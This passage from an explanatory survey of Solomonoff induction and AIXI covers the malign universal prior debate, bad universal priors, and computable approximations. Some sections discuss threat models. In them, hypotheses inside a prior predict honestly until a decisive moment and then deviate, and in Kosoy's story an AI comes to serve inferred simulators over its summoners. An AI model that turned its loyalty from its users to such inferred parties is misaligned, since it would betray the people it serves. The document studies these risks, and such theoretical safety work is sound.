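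According to Wentworth, the guarantee fails when the data depend on the inductor's own predictions. One example is AIXI, whose actions change what it observes. Another is a world where someone runs a copy of the inductor to see what it will predict and makes the opposite happen. Such a world contains an uncomputable object, so it isn't among M's hypotheses. Wentworth concludes that M is malign only in environments where we already knew that Solomonoff induction fails. He expects the problem to disappear once someone finds a good theory of agents that are part of their world.

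A reply to the review raises the problem that we can't get feedback on some decisions. If the agents in M can recognize those decisions, they can predict honestly everywhere else. Wentworth answered that feedback matters only as information, and that we need to be able to tell which answer is right for every class of question an agent in M could recognize, so that we can include examples in the training data. A further reply objected that we would also have to identify the dangerous inputs in advance, or the system could cause a catastrophe the first time it encountered one.

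I find no way around this reply for a decision that arises only once.

However many observations we collect, those that the simulators and the honest hypothesis predict equally well don't change the odds between them. More data rule out only the simulators who would have deviated by now.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument. He reasoned that if M gives weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation, then so should we, and calling this an attack makes no sense. He also thought that Adversaria did not make the pointer any shorter, since its inhabitants have to specify our planet too.

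He changed his mind in 2025, after discussions at a conference with Abram Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant of *Logical Induction*, and especially Sam Eisenstat, who developed the theory of condensation. He was persuaded by the point that Solomonoff induction does not favor hypotheses in which a computer does the predicting. Under M, the data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and a hypothesis that places the sensor on a robot needs extra bits to specify this. But we know that anything that predicts our universe is part of it. The simulators care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis includes this information with almost no extra bits.

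Wyeth still doubts that the saving is large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that contains Adversaria's physics needs few extra bits to define intelligence. An honest program could use the same definition to find the inhabited planets in Predictoria. It would then be only slightly longer than the simulators' program, so the simulators could not save 100 bits. Perhaps the main crux of the debate is whether an honest program can describe "a place where someone uses M for an important decision" in as few bits as the simulators' program needs to find one.

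He lists several other obstacles for Adversaria:

- Its laws must be simple, and they must produce intelligent life without help. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be shorter to use that description to point at Predictoria.
- Life must evolve fairly quickly, because a late date takes more bits to specify. Demski noticed this problem.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake.
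- They need a large amount of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes.

Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to work out what Adversaria wants.

The problem of dates may have a solution. Specifying one year in 13.8 billion takes about 34 bits, but a program could instead start reading when a particular pattern appears at a particular place. The simulators could then take as long as they liked to produce the pattern. The honest hypothesis also has to specify when its data begin, so only the difference in length between the two specifications matters.

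Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that Adversaria would not greatly outweigh the alternatives and would lose weight over time. He guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

### Cancellation, computability and cost

Simulators with different aims might cancel each other out, and since they could foresee this, they might not try. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could intervene with a probability of 1% and gain a hundredth of the benefit on average, which could still be worth the effort.

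Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by making it depend on precise historical data. The simulators couldn't tell which machine we would use without simulating that history, so they would find it harder to concentrate on us. But this works only if simulating detailed histories takes a lot of computation and simulators in different universes can't cooperate.

The blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) whether the long discussion had missed the simple difficulty that the simulators live inside a program, and no program can compute M. A universe in which someone uses M itself is therefore uncomputable, and the simulators can't simulate it exactly. If the user has only an approximation of M, the simulators must study that approximation. But it may contain only rough versions of the simulators, who use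 a still rougher version of the approximation, and so on. Nobody has shown where this regress leads.

The same difficulty makes the argument less urgent, because nobody can use M. LessWrong's list *Malign Prior Arguments* includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu also allows that the problem might not matter in the real world, but he reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training also favours some hypotheses over others.

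Another reason to worry less is that an inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly, since it could have used them to be that smart. Kosoy disputes the premise, arguing that a real AI would reason about the attackers in general terms instead of simulating them. It could then infer what they would do, which needn't take much computation.

### Is Solomonoff induction essential to the argument?

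David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the case for malignity depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. Suppose someone has good reason to believe that a powerful civilization would simulate many people in exactly her position. She should then take seriously that she is one of them and that the simulators control what she sees next. This reasoning doesn't depend on program length or a universal machine.

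The general version applies more widely, but it lacks M's weights, which determine how likely the simulation is. Without them, one must argue separately that such civilizations exist and would run the simulations. Critics also object that "we are in a simulation" is compatible with any observation, so it gives no information about what the simulators want. Wyeth accepts that several groups of simulators with different values would be hard to predict, but adds that if M favoured only one universe containing simulators, it would also favour that universe's values. Even several groups might push in a common direction.

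If M is not essential, replacing it with a computable prior may not help. A comment under Wyeth's post proposes giving equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. The usual guarantee still holds, since the total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the class by at most about that predictor's complexity in bits. The time limit would exclude exact simulations of both Adversaria and our own universe. The remaining programs would be approximate predictors, some of which might have goals of their own. These could predict well for a long time and then use the same allowance of errors that the guarantee permits.

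The speed prior, which penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, has a similar weakness. A program that runs for $10^{30}$ steps is penalized by about 100 bits, which would cancel a saving of 100 bits if the honest program were fast. But the honest program also simulates a universe, so its penalty is similar. *Some problems with making induction benign* adds that a malign hypothesis could avoid the simulation by using an algorithm like a logical inductor to estimate how likely it is that Earth is a replica. A commenter there asked how such an algorithm could find out what the simulators would print without simulating them, and the question remains open.

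### Is the fault in decision theory?

Some critics think the problem lies less in M's beliefs than in what an agent does with them. An agent that refuses on principle to act on such beliefs gives simulators no reason to simulate it, just as someone who never pays blackmailers is a poor target. One comment under Wyeth's post suggests that the malign prior may only be a problem for agents with a bad decision theory.

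The reply is that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and the model comes from its prior. The agent experiences malign hypotheses as its own beliefs, for example that most available actions lead to disaster, rather than as messages from outsiders. To ignore such a belief, it would need another belief about which of its beliefs to distrust.

A more modest proposal, in the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign*, is that an agent that cares about consequences should act as if it were on the real Earth, because the real Earth has more influence over the universe than a replica does. If the real Earth has a billionth of the weight but a trillion times as much depends on what happens there, it counts for a thousand times more in the decision. If the simulators had saved 100 bits, the stakes would have to differ by a factor of more than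 $10^{30}$ for the real Earth to count for more.

This also assumes that the agent already knows what it values. An AI that learns its values by observing a person has to predict what that person would do, and simulators could corrupt those predictions. The comment therefore describes the proposal as moving the problem elsewhere.

### Bridge rules and agreement between agents

Kosoy reviewed Xu's post and objected to his description of Solomonoff induction as strange. In her view, the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, reasons about its own observations as a Cartesian agent does, and can work out which civilizations simple universes tend to produce, a subject she calls metacosmology. Every powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity, and hoping that an AI won't discover metacosmology is risky, so she wants to remove the Cartesian boundary.

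She explains the problem with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. She discovers that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. This would explain her position, so she concludes that the simulators are her true summoners and sets out to serve them.

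A commenter asked Kosoy whether she would believe the simulators' story herself if she thought about it long enough and, if not, why an intelligent AI would. She answered that it depends on one's position. Simulators have a reason to target the Holy One but not a milkmaid, so the milkmaid should find the story much less convincing, even though both live in the same world.

An AI and its user could therefore see the same evidence and reach different conclusions about whether the world is real. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem normally rules this out, because it shows that two people with the same prior can't assign different probabilities to an event if both probabilities are common knowledge between them. But Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, because each prior is about one agent's own observations.

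Physicalist hypotheses are not tied to one agent's observations, so Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy an agreement theorem similar to Aumann's. If so, an AI and its user would come to the same beliefs. When she discussed Xu's post, she had neither proved the theorem nor stated it exactly. The theorem would not rule out a simulation hypothesis that explained something about the laws of physics, such as the value of the fine-structure constant. Kosoy thinks an AI would be right to take such a hypothesis seriously.

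Kosoy claims only that physicalism removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses. An AI could then use a confidence threshold and ask for help whenever hypotheses with enough weight disagree. One reply objected that this works only if the honest hypothesis is no more than about 30 bits longer than the malign ones, since otherwise the honest hypothesis would have less than a billionth of the weight. Removing bridge rules may not be enough, because the simulators would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain better than the true one once only the laws of physics remained. Neither side had a calculation to settle the question.

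A Cartesian agent might also learn physicalism, since one of its hypotheses could be a physicalist agent that reasons well about the world and predicts accurately. Kosoy thinks this might replace one problem with another, because such a hypothesis would be an agent with its own goals.

### Real replicas of Earth

Kosoy, Wyeth and Wentworth all connect malignness with Solomonoff induction leaving the agent out of the world, but they disagree about how much this matters and how to fix it. *Some problems with making induction benign* gives a reason to doubt that any such fix would be enough. The post came out of conversations with "Scott, Critch, and Paul", evidently Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano. Garrabrant and Critch both worked on *Logical Induction*.

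The post considers an inductor that accounts for being a physical object in the universe. Suppose alien civilizations in the same universe build many inductors, feed them the same observations as ours, and then continue with bits that suit the aliens. Most inductors that have seen our data would then be the aliens', so ours should predict the aliens' continuation. If simulations somehow don't count, the aliens can use real planets that resemble Earth, which the post calls zoos, and interfere there.

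Here the inductor correctly believes that most observers with its data live in zoos, so the problem doesn't come from a mistake about bridge rules. The post considers giving more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe. But someone would have to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could exploit any error in that decision. A comment proposes letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using almost no bits, so that "wherever this code runs" becomes a short pointer. This resembles what Kosoy and Appel later did, though the commenter expected it only to give the honest hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the malign ones.

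### Computationalism and logical induction

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) uses Solomonoff induction in a related debate. It presents the writer cube_flipper's argument against computationalism, the view that a brain's conscious experience depends entirely on the computations it carries out. The argument bears on Kosoy's proposal because she regards infra-Bayesianism as a formal version of computationalism.

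In M, bridge rules based on computation must include a way to recognize a computation in physical matter, and Kosoy and Appel needed the bridge transform to define one. If these rules are long, M will give more weight to hypotheses that read observations directly from physical quantities. Kosoy's hypotheses contain no bridge rules, so they don't have this added length. An argument about which hypotheses M favours therefore doesn't refute her theory, but it may show that an agent using M would be slow to adopt it.

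Wentworth also asked whether the guarantee for large amounts of data extends to logical inductors, which can reason about their own predictions, and said he didn't know. Even if it does, the logical induction criterion wouldn't prevent the attack, because the criterion allows one false price at a decisive moment.

Reflective oracles may not help either. One person who replied to Wentworth suspected that a predictor with one would have the same problem. Kusum's later results are consistent with this. They cover sequences that depend on the predictor's own forecasts, which removes the exception Wentworth relied on, but they bound only the total loss, so a single large error is still possible.

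## Does it matter that the ideal is uncomputable and depends on a chosen machine?

The debate about malign priors depends on whether one program is 10, 30 or 100 bits shorter than another. Changing the universal machine can produce a difference of that size by itself. The invariance theorem bounds this effect, but the bound can be large.

### A 300-bit constant on little data

Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let A and B be two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under A, every bit is 0. Under B, the first thousand bits are 0 and all later bits are 1. Suppose the shortest program on U is 20 bits long for A and 40 bits long for B.

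We can now design another machine, V. If its input begins with a 0, V prints the sequence that B predicts. If its input begins with 300 ones, V runs the rest of the input exactly as U would. V is universal because it can run any program written for U with 300 extra bits at the start. If 300 bits are also enough to describe V to U, the invariance theorem holds for these two machines with a constant of 300.

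| Machine | Length of A | Length of B | Odds after a thousand zeros, counting only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 bits | 40 bits | About a million to 1 that the next bit is 0 |
| V | 320 bits | 1 bit | About $10^{96}$ to 1 that the next bit is 1 |

The thousand zeros fit both hypotheses perfectly, so they don't change each machine's initial ranking. If the next bit is 0, that rules out B, and someone using V will predict well from then on. By domination, the total log-loss of V's prior on an endless run of zeros is at most 320 bits, but 319 of those bits may come from the 1,001st prediction.

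A false hypothesis that allows for noise takes longer to rule out. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by a tenth of a bit on average, overcoming a 300-bit handicap takes about 3,000 observations.

The philosopher Sven Neth calls machines like U "natural" and machines like V "gruesome". "Gruesome" comes from "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't determine which description we should extend to the next one. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth points out that Solomonoff induction favours green only if we have already chosen a natural machine.

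In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines mathematically. He assigned each machine a probability of simulating each other machine, based on the lengths of the translators, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but then we have to justify the choice of reference machine.

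### What survives a change of machine

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the chosen machine, but the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. If we fix the sequence first, Sterkenburg notes, we can then choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

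The choice of machine also matters little for long-run prediction. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions based on either machine converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other. But for any two universal priors, there are individual sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, unlike the theorem about natural latents, is not protected against a change of machine. If the programs that translate between two machines are 300 bits long, switching machines can multiply the weight of an environment by up to $2^{300}$. Log-loss depends on the logarithm of a weight, so this factor adds only 300 bits to a total that may cover millions of predictions. But an intelligence score is an average between 0 and 1 that uses the weights themselves, so the same factor can move it from one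 end of the scale to the other.

For example, suppose that in one environment an agent gets a reward of 1 forever if its first action is left and 0 forever if it is right. We can choose a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 among all the others. Every agent that goes left first then scores above 0.999, and every agent that goes right first scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

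### Universal priors that ruin AIXI

AIXI maximizes the same average, so its behaviour also depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct two universal priors that make it behave badly.

**The indifference prior** applies to an AIXI that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. It uses a universal machine that reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. All strings of m extra bits have the same weight, so the rest of the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. Every plan therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's choices depend only on how it breaks ties. The machine has no programs shorter than m bits, and the construction fails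 if the agent's lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

**The dogmatic prior** makes AIXI follow any computable policy we choose, such as doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

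$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is still universal, since every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the total weight while the agent obeys, because ν and ξ predict the same observations and no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent therefore expects at most 1% of the maximum reward if it disobeys, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by obeying.

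As with the threats from simulators, AIXI never tests the prediction and so never learns that it is false. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will be right a third of the time, worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune because later losses don't matter to it.

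Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these deliberately constructed priors unnatural, but the dogmatic prior needs only a small change to the machine. By their estimate, running ordinary programs on the new machine takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy and ε, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. Requiring translators to be short would therefore do little to exclude this machine.

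The results also remove most of the senses in which Hutter had shown AIXI to be optimal. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if we measure intelligence with AIXI's own machine. On another machine, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and a policy that does nothing can score close to the highest. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but so is every policy in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there is a computable environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival.

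Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes the problem this way and suggests more exploration as a remedy. So research that uses only K or long-run prediction can leave the machine unspecified and accept an unknown constant, but research that makes claims about how AIXI would act has to specify the machine or show that the claims hold for every machine.

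### Putnam's argument against a computable universal predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that an ideal inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

The proof uses the construction that also shows M to be uncomputable, in which a program computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and outputs the less likely bit. The simplest case is a predictor that always gives each bit a probability of one half. If the program outputs 0 when the bits are equally likely, it outputs only zeros, a pattern this predictor never learns. We could add "all zeros" to the predictor's hypotheses, but the new predictor would fail on a different computable sequence.

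Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff induction as an attempt to escape from this proof. We could define a universal predictor as one that converges to the true probabilities for every computable source. A weighted mixture of all computable probability measures does this, but the guarantee covers nature only if nature is computable, which is hard to establish. It seems safer to assume that our own methods are computable. We could then call a predictor universal if it does about as well as any computable method on every sequence, whatever produces the data. The same mixture qualifies, because its extra log-loss relative to any computable predictor is bounded. But the mixture isn't computable, so under this assumption it isn't a method we could use.

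M seems to solve the problem, since it belongs to the class that it dominates, but its predictions are only limit-computable. If we accept all limit-computable methods, Putnam's proof applies again, so no limit-computable method learns every limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability. Hutter had proved a related result in 2003, that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

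M might still be the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, but Sterkenburg replies that we could equally say it fails both, since it is not computable and it covers more than the computable sources. He also argues that using M to make a prediction requires stopping the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program can decide this, we cannot decide it systematically either, so we cannot reach the ideal.

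### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have a standard response to the worry that the choice of machine seems arbitrary, which is that all universal priors agree in the long run. They also point out that we can approximate M even though it is uncomputable. Neth argues that they can't give both answers at once.

The first answer relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two people start with different priors, but neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, then each is certain that their predictions will converge as they see more of the same data. Any two universal priors, once rescaled into proper probability measures, meet this condition because they dominate each other.

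Computable approximations to the universal prior need not converge on the same predictions. By Putnam's proof, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. Suppose Ann is certain that the bits are fair coin tosses, while Ben gives probability one half to that hypothesis and one half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. Both priors are computable. After twenty zeros, Ben is about 99.9999% sure that the sequence is all zeros, while Ann still gives that sequence probability zero and gives the next bit an even chance of being 0. Further zeros make Ben more confident and don't change Ann's probabilities, so the same evidence never brings them into agreement.

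Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that this pattern is general. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another excludes, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two to maximal disagreement. So two approximations may disagree forever if one uses a natural machine and the other a gruesome one, or even if they use the same machine but different methods of approximation.

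We could restrict ourselves to approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. Their predictions would then converge, but they would also have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Another reply is that M is our real prior, and approximations are only tools for calculating what it implies. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that anyone can have an uncomputable prior. It seems plausible that a physical agent, human or AI, can represent and act on only computable priors.

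The dilemma is most serious for the claim that M gives real agents an objective starting point. It is less of a problem for researchers who use M only in proofs. The domination theorems in *Logical Induction*, for example, are about M itself and hold for every universal machine. These researchers need only the first answer, but they can't assume that a theorem about M also holds for a system that approximates it.

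### The ideal as a standard to approach

The best way to defend M is to accept that nobody will ever use it directly and to treat it as an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff thought it could serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Philosophers similarly study rules for ideal reasoners that people can't fully obey but can try to approach. We can choose one machine in advance, such as one that runs a common programming language, and then raise the limits on program length and running time as our computers improve. For any string x, our estimate of M(x) then rises towards the true value.

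The theory can also measure progress towards this ideal. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) applies domination to limited classes of programs. A weighted mixture of such a class isn't universal, but its extra loss is bounded whenever the data come from a source in the class. If a larger class includes a program that can simulate every member of a smaller class, its mixture dominates the smaller class's mixture. Computable predictors therefore form a hierarchy, with M at the top.

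In Bloem's construction, each level of the hierarchy adds a fixed number of bits to the extra loss that the guarantee allows. If each level adds 10 bits, the predictor at level 10 could lose up to 100 bits more than the one at level 0 on some data. With a class of small neural networks that can each carry out one step of a universal machine's computation, the hierarchy eventually covers the machine run for any fixed number of steps. But the allowed extra loss grows with the number of steps, so this doesn't prove domination of M itself.

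Sterkenburg has two objections to treating M as a gold standard. First, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M if we pick a suitable machine and limits, so it is uninformative to call machine learning a gradual approach to M. Second, the advice to approximate M amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. We can't use it to decide which approximations are better in the short term, and every computable approximation lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive.

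Bloem's hierarchy partly answers the second objection, because a predictor that is no longer universally reliable can still be reliable for its own class. But the hierarchy doesn't determine which class to choose if we can run only a million programs. Choosing one machine in advance answers the first objection, but we then need a reason for the choice. The guarantees that justify M don't provide one, because they hold equally for every universal machine. The comparison with chess is also weaker here, because all correct versions of Shannon's exhaustive search give a position the same value, while approximations to M based on different machines approach different limits.

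*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) is more positive and defines optimal learning relative to an "information vantage point", such as the information available in 1960. On one reading, choosing a machine then means stating what the learner already knows. This makes the dependence on the machine easier to accept, but it means giving up the claim that M is a neutral starting point.

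### Computable substitutes and what they guarantee

The simplest computable substitute for the ideal considers only programs of at most L bits that use at most T steps per symbol, and weights them by length. The usual bound on extra loss then holds only for these programs. The method also needs a great deal of computation, since with L = 100 there may be around $10^{30}$ programs to run for each prediction.

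The **speed prior**, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, sets no fixed limit on running time. In a simple version, a program with ℓ bits that needs t steps to print the data has weight $2^{-\ell}/t$. Programs that need more than a million steps contribute at most a millionth to the total, so we can calculate the prior to any accuracy by stopping after enough steps. The extra loss is at most $\ell + \log_2 t$ bits. For a 1,000-bit program that needs $n^2$ steps to print n symbols, this is about 1,040 bits after a million symbols and 1,060 after a billion. Unlike M's bound, this one grows forever, but very slowly.

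Putnam's argument applies to the speed prior because the prior is computable. On the sequence that always contradicts its predictions, the prior loses at least about $n$ bits over the first $n$ symbols. The bound on extra loss still holds, so a program of length $\ell$ that generates this sequence must need at least about $2^{n-\ell}$ steps. The program spends almost all of that time calculating the prior's predictions, so computing the speed prior precisely enough to make them must take exponential time, at least on this sequence. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites 2016 work by Filan and colleagues that proves loss guarantees for speed priors under additional assumptions about the source.

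AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers agent programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its value, then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as every accepted program, as measured by the universal mixture, but needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is more than $10^{33}$ steps to choose one action.

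AIXItl uses a universal mixture to measure value, so a bad prior can mislead it too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action. The agent acts only on value estimates it can prove, so it has no program to follow when its prior is based on a machine whose behaviour the proof system can't verify.

Kosoy considers such methods far too slow. She is looking for a "frugal universal prior", which would favour simple hypotheses from a rich class and still let an agent learn and plan efficiently. Her efficiently computable counterpart to Kolmogorov complexity is a related idea, but she had not published it when she reviewed *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, so others had no definition or theorem to check.

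| Substitute | What it covers | Guarantee it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on length and time | Programs within the limits | Extra loss of at most the program's length | No guarantee outside the limits |
| Speed prior | All programs that keep printing | Extra loss of at most the length plus the logarithm of the running time | Exponential running time |
| AIXItl | Agents within the limits whose estimates have a proof | At least as good as any of these agents | The result depends on the prior and the proof system |
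| Frugal universal prior | A rich class of hypotheses | Efficient learning is the aim | No public theorem when Kosoy mentioned her complexity measure |

The only guarantees here that resemble Solomonoff's are about prediction. AIXItl's guarantee compares it with other agents as judged by its own prior, so it doesn't ensure good results in the actual environment. MC-AIXI, a practical agent that Joel Veness and colleagues presented in 2011, replaces the mixture over all programs with one over a much smaller family of predictive models and searches through possible plans by random sampling.

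### Small average errors and rare environments

We can also train a model to imitate a universal mixture instead of calculating the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much of the guarantee survives if the imitation isn't perfect. Suppose that the model's average log-loss, over environments drawn from the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. Averaged over the prior, the additional prediction error is then of order η. But in a particular environment μ of complexity K(μ), the bound on the total squared error becomes

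$$O\big(K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\big)$$

With an exact mixture, the bound for an environment of complexity 20 is of order 20. If η is 0.001 bits, the second term adds about 1,000. Such an environment has a weight of about one in a million and hardly appears in training, so an excess loss of 1,000 bits there raises the average by only 0.001 bits. Li and Teng also prove that infinitely many environments have errors of this order, so a better proof cannot remove the term.

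Suwandi extends the result to agents. An agent that plans with a learned model decides which situations it faces, and tends to choose those where the model is too optimistic. If it reaches some situation 100 times as often as the training process did, the error there can be 100 times as large. This factor can multiply the one for rare environments, which would turn 1,000 into 100,000, but the two don't always combine this way. The rarity of an environment matters only if earlier observations have already pointed to it, because the agent is then in a situation that training seldom covered.

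Suwandi shows that some computable predictors also have the penalty, so it doesn't come from uncomputability. These results weaken the idea of approaching a gold standard, because a system can be very close to the ideal on average and still far from it in its own environment. The bound also depends on the machine, since the machine determines which environments are rare.

### Do trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

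Researchers have tried to train networks to do this directly. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports training several types of network on the output of a universal machine running random programs. Larger models predicted better, and large transformers, the type of network behind current language models, transferred what they learned to other tasks. Bloem passed random text through randomly generated neural networks to give it structure, then trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting samples. Without further training, his models predicted Wikipedia text and computer code clearly better than a simple statistical model that used the same context, but they did not beat the simple model on most of the artificial tests. In one test, six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse order, so half of all bits are perfectly predictable, but his models didn't learn this.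 Bloem says that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

Evidence about ordinary language models is more indirect. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarizes it, including Wan and Mei's finding that models improve more when trained further on examples they had predicted badly. This fits a Bayesian predictor, which changes most after seeing data it had given low probability, but many other learning methods would behave the same way. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison to Solomonoff induction.

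Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who chose the parameters of neural networks at random and found that the networks mostly computed functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. He finds the result interesting but sees no link to M in particular, because every predictor favours whatever is short in some code. We would need to know which data this particular preference suits.

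According to Suwandi, none of this work certifies that any deployed model approximates a universal mixture closely enough for the error bounds to apply. Low loss on a model's own training text isn't sufficient, since the bounds require the training environments to come from the universal prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) argues that earlier theories of universal induction did not directly lead to practical training objectives for neural networks. It links transformer weights to Turing machine programs and uses this link to derive bounds on how well its training objectives can compress data. Like the invariance theorem, these bounds are asymptotic, so they don't determine how well a particular network will perform on a particular amount of data.

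## Can AIXI's gaps be repaired within algorithmic information theory?

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism each replace part of the mathematics behind AIXI. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, would rather keep AIXI and extend it. In his post sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, he argues that universal artificial intelligence, roughly the theory of AIXI, should be "a central paradigm for agent foundations". Critics usually describe AIXI's limitations informally, and Wyeth wants to turn these descriptions into theorems about AIXI and its close relatives. He expects that researchers can then repair many of the limitations with the same tools, and that others will not arise in practice.

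### Four principles behind AIXI

One reason to keep AIXI would be that its definition follows from demands any sensible agent should meet. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on a predictor's behaviour, without assuming that the predictor represents probabilities internally.

- **Computability.** A guess about how a sequence continues should take the form of a program that prints the guess.
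- **Rationality.** The predictor's choices should depend in a consistent way on the rewards for right and wrong guesses.
- **Indifference.** Before any data arrive, the choice between programs should depend only on their lengths and on the rewards.
- **Time consistency.** A new observation should not change the choice if the chosen program predicted that observation and the rewards are the same.

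Sunehag and Hutter define rationality through bets whose payoff depends on which program generates the sequence. A rational predictor that accepts two bets must also accept them together and at any stakes. It must accept a bet that can't lose, and if it rejects a bet, it must accept the opposite side. They prove that a predictor obeying these rules acts as if it weighted each program and judged bets by expected payoff. Indifference then sets the weights by program length, and time consistency makes the predictor update them by conditioning. Extending the same demands to an agent whose actions affect the sequence leads to AIXI.

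An infra-Bayesian agent breaks the rule that an agent must always be willing to take one side of a bet. Suppose it allows any probability from 30% to 70% that the next bit is 1, and someone offers it an even $1 bet on that bit. Betting on either value has a worst-case expected loss of 40 cents, so the agent refuses both sides. The derivation therefore counts against Kosoy's theory only if a rational agent must follow this rule.

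Applying indifference also requires choosing a code for the possibilities. Suppose a box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit a quarter. If each object has its own symbol, all three get a third. Sunehag and Hutter allow only codes based on universal machines, whose weights agree up to a constant factor. A badly chosen machine can still mislead AIXI because of that constant, so the four principles do not settle which machine to use.

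### The grain of truth problem

AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. Computable agents have a similar difficulty. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes.

Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know which game they are playing, repeat it forever, and act optimally given their beliefs about each other. They showed that if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that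 class.

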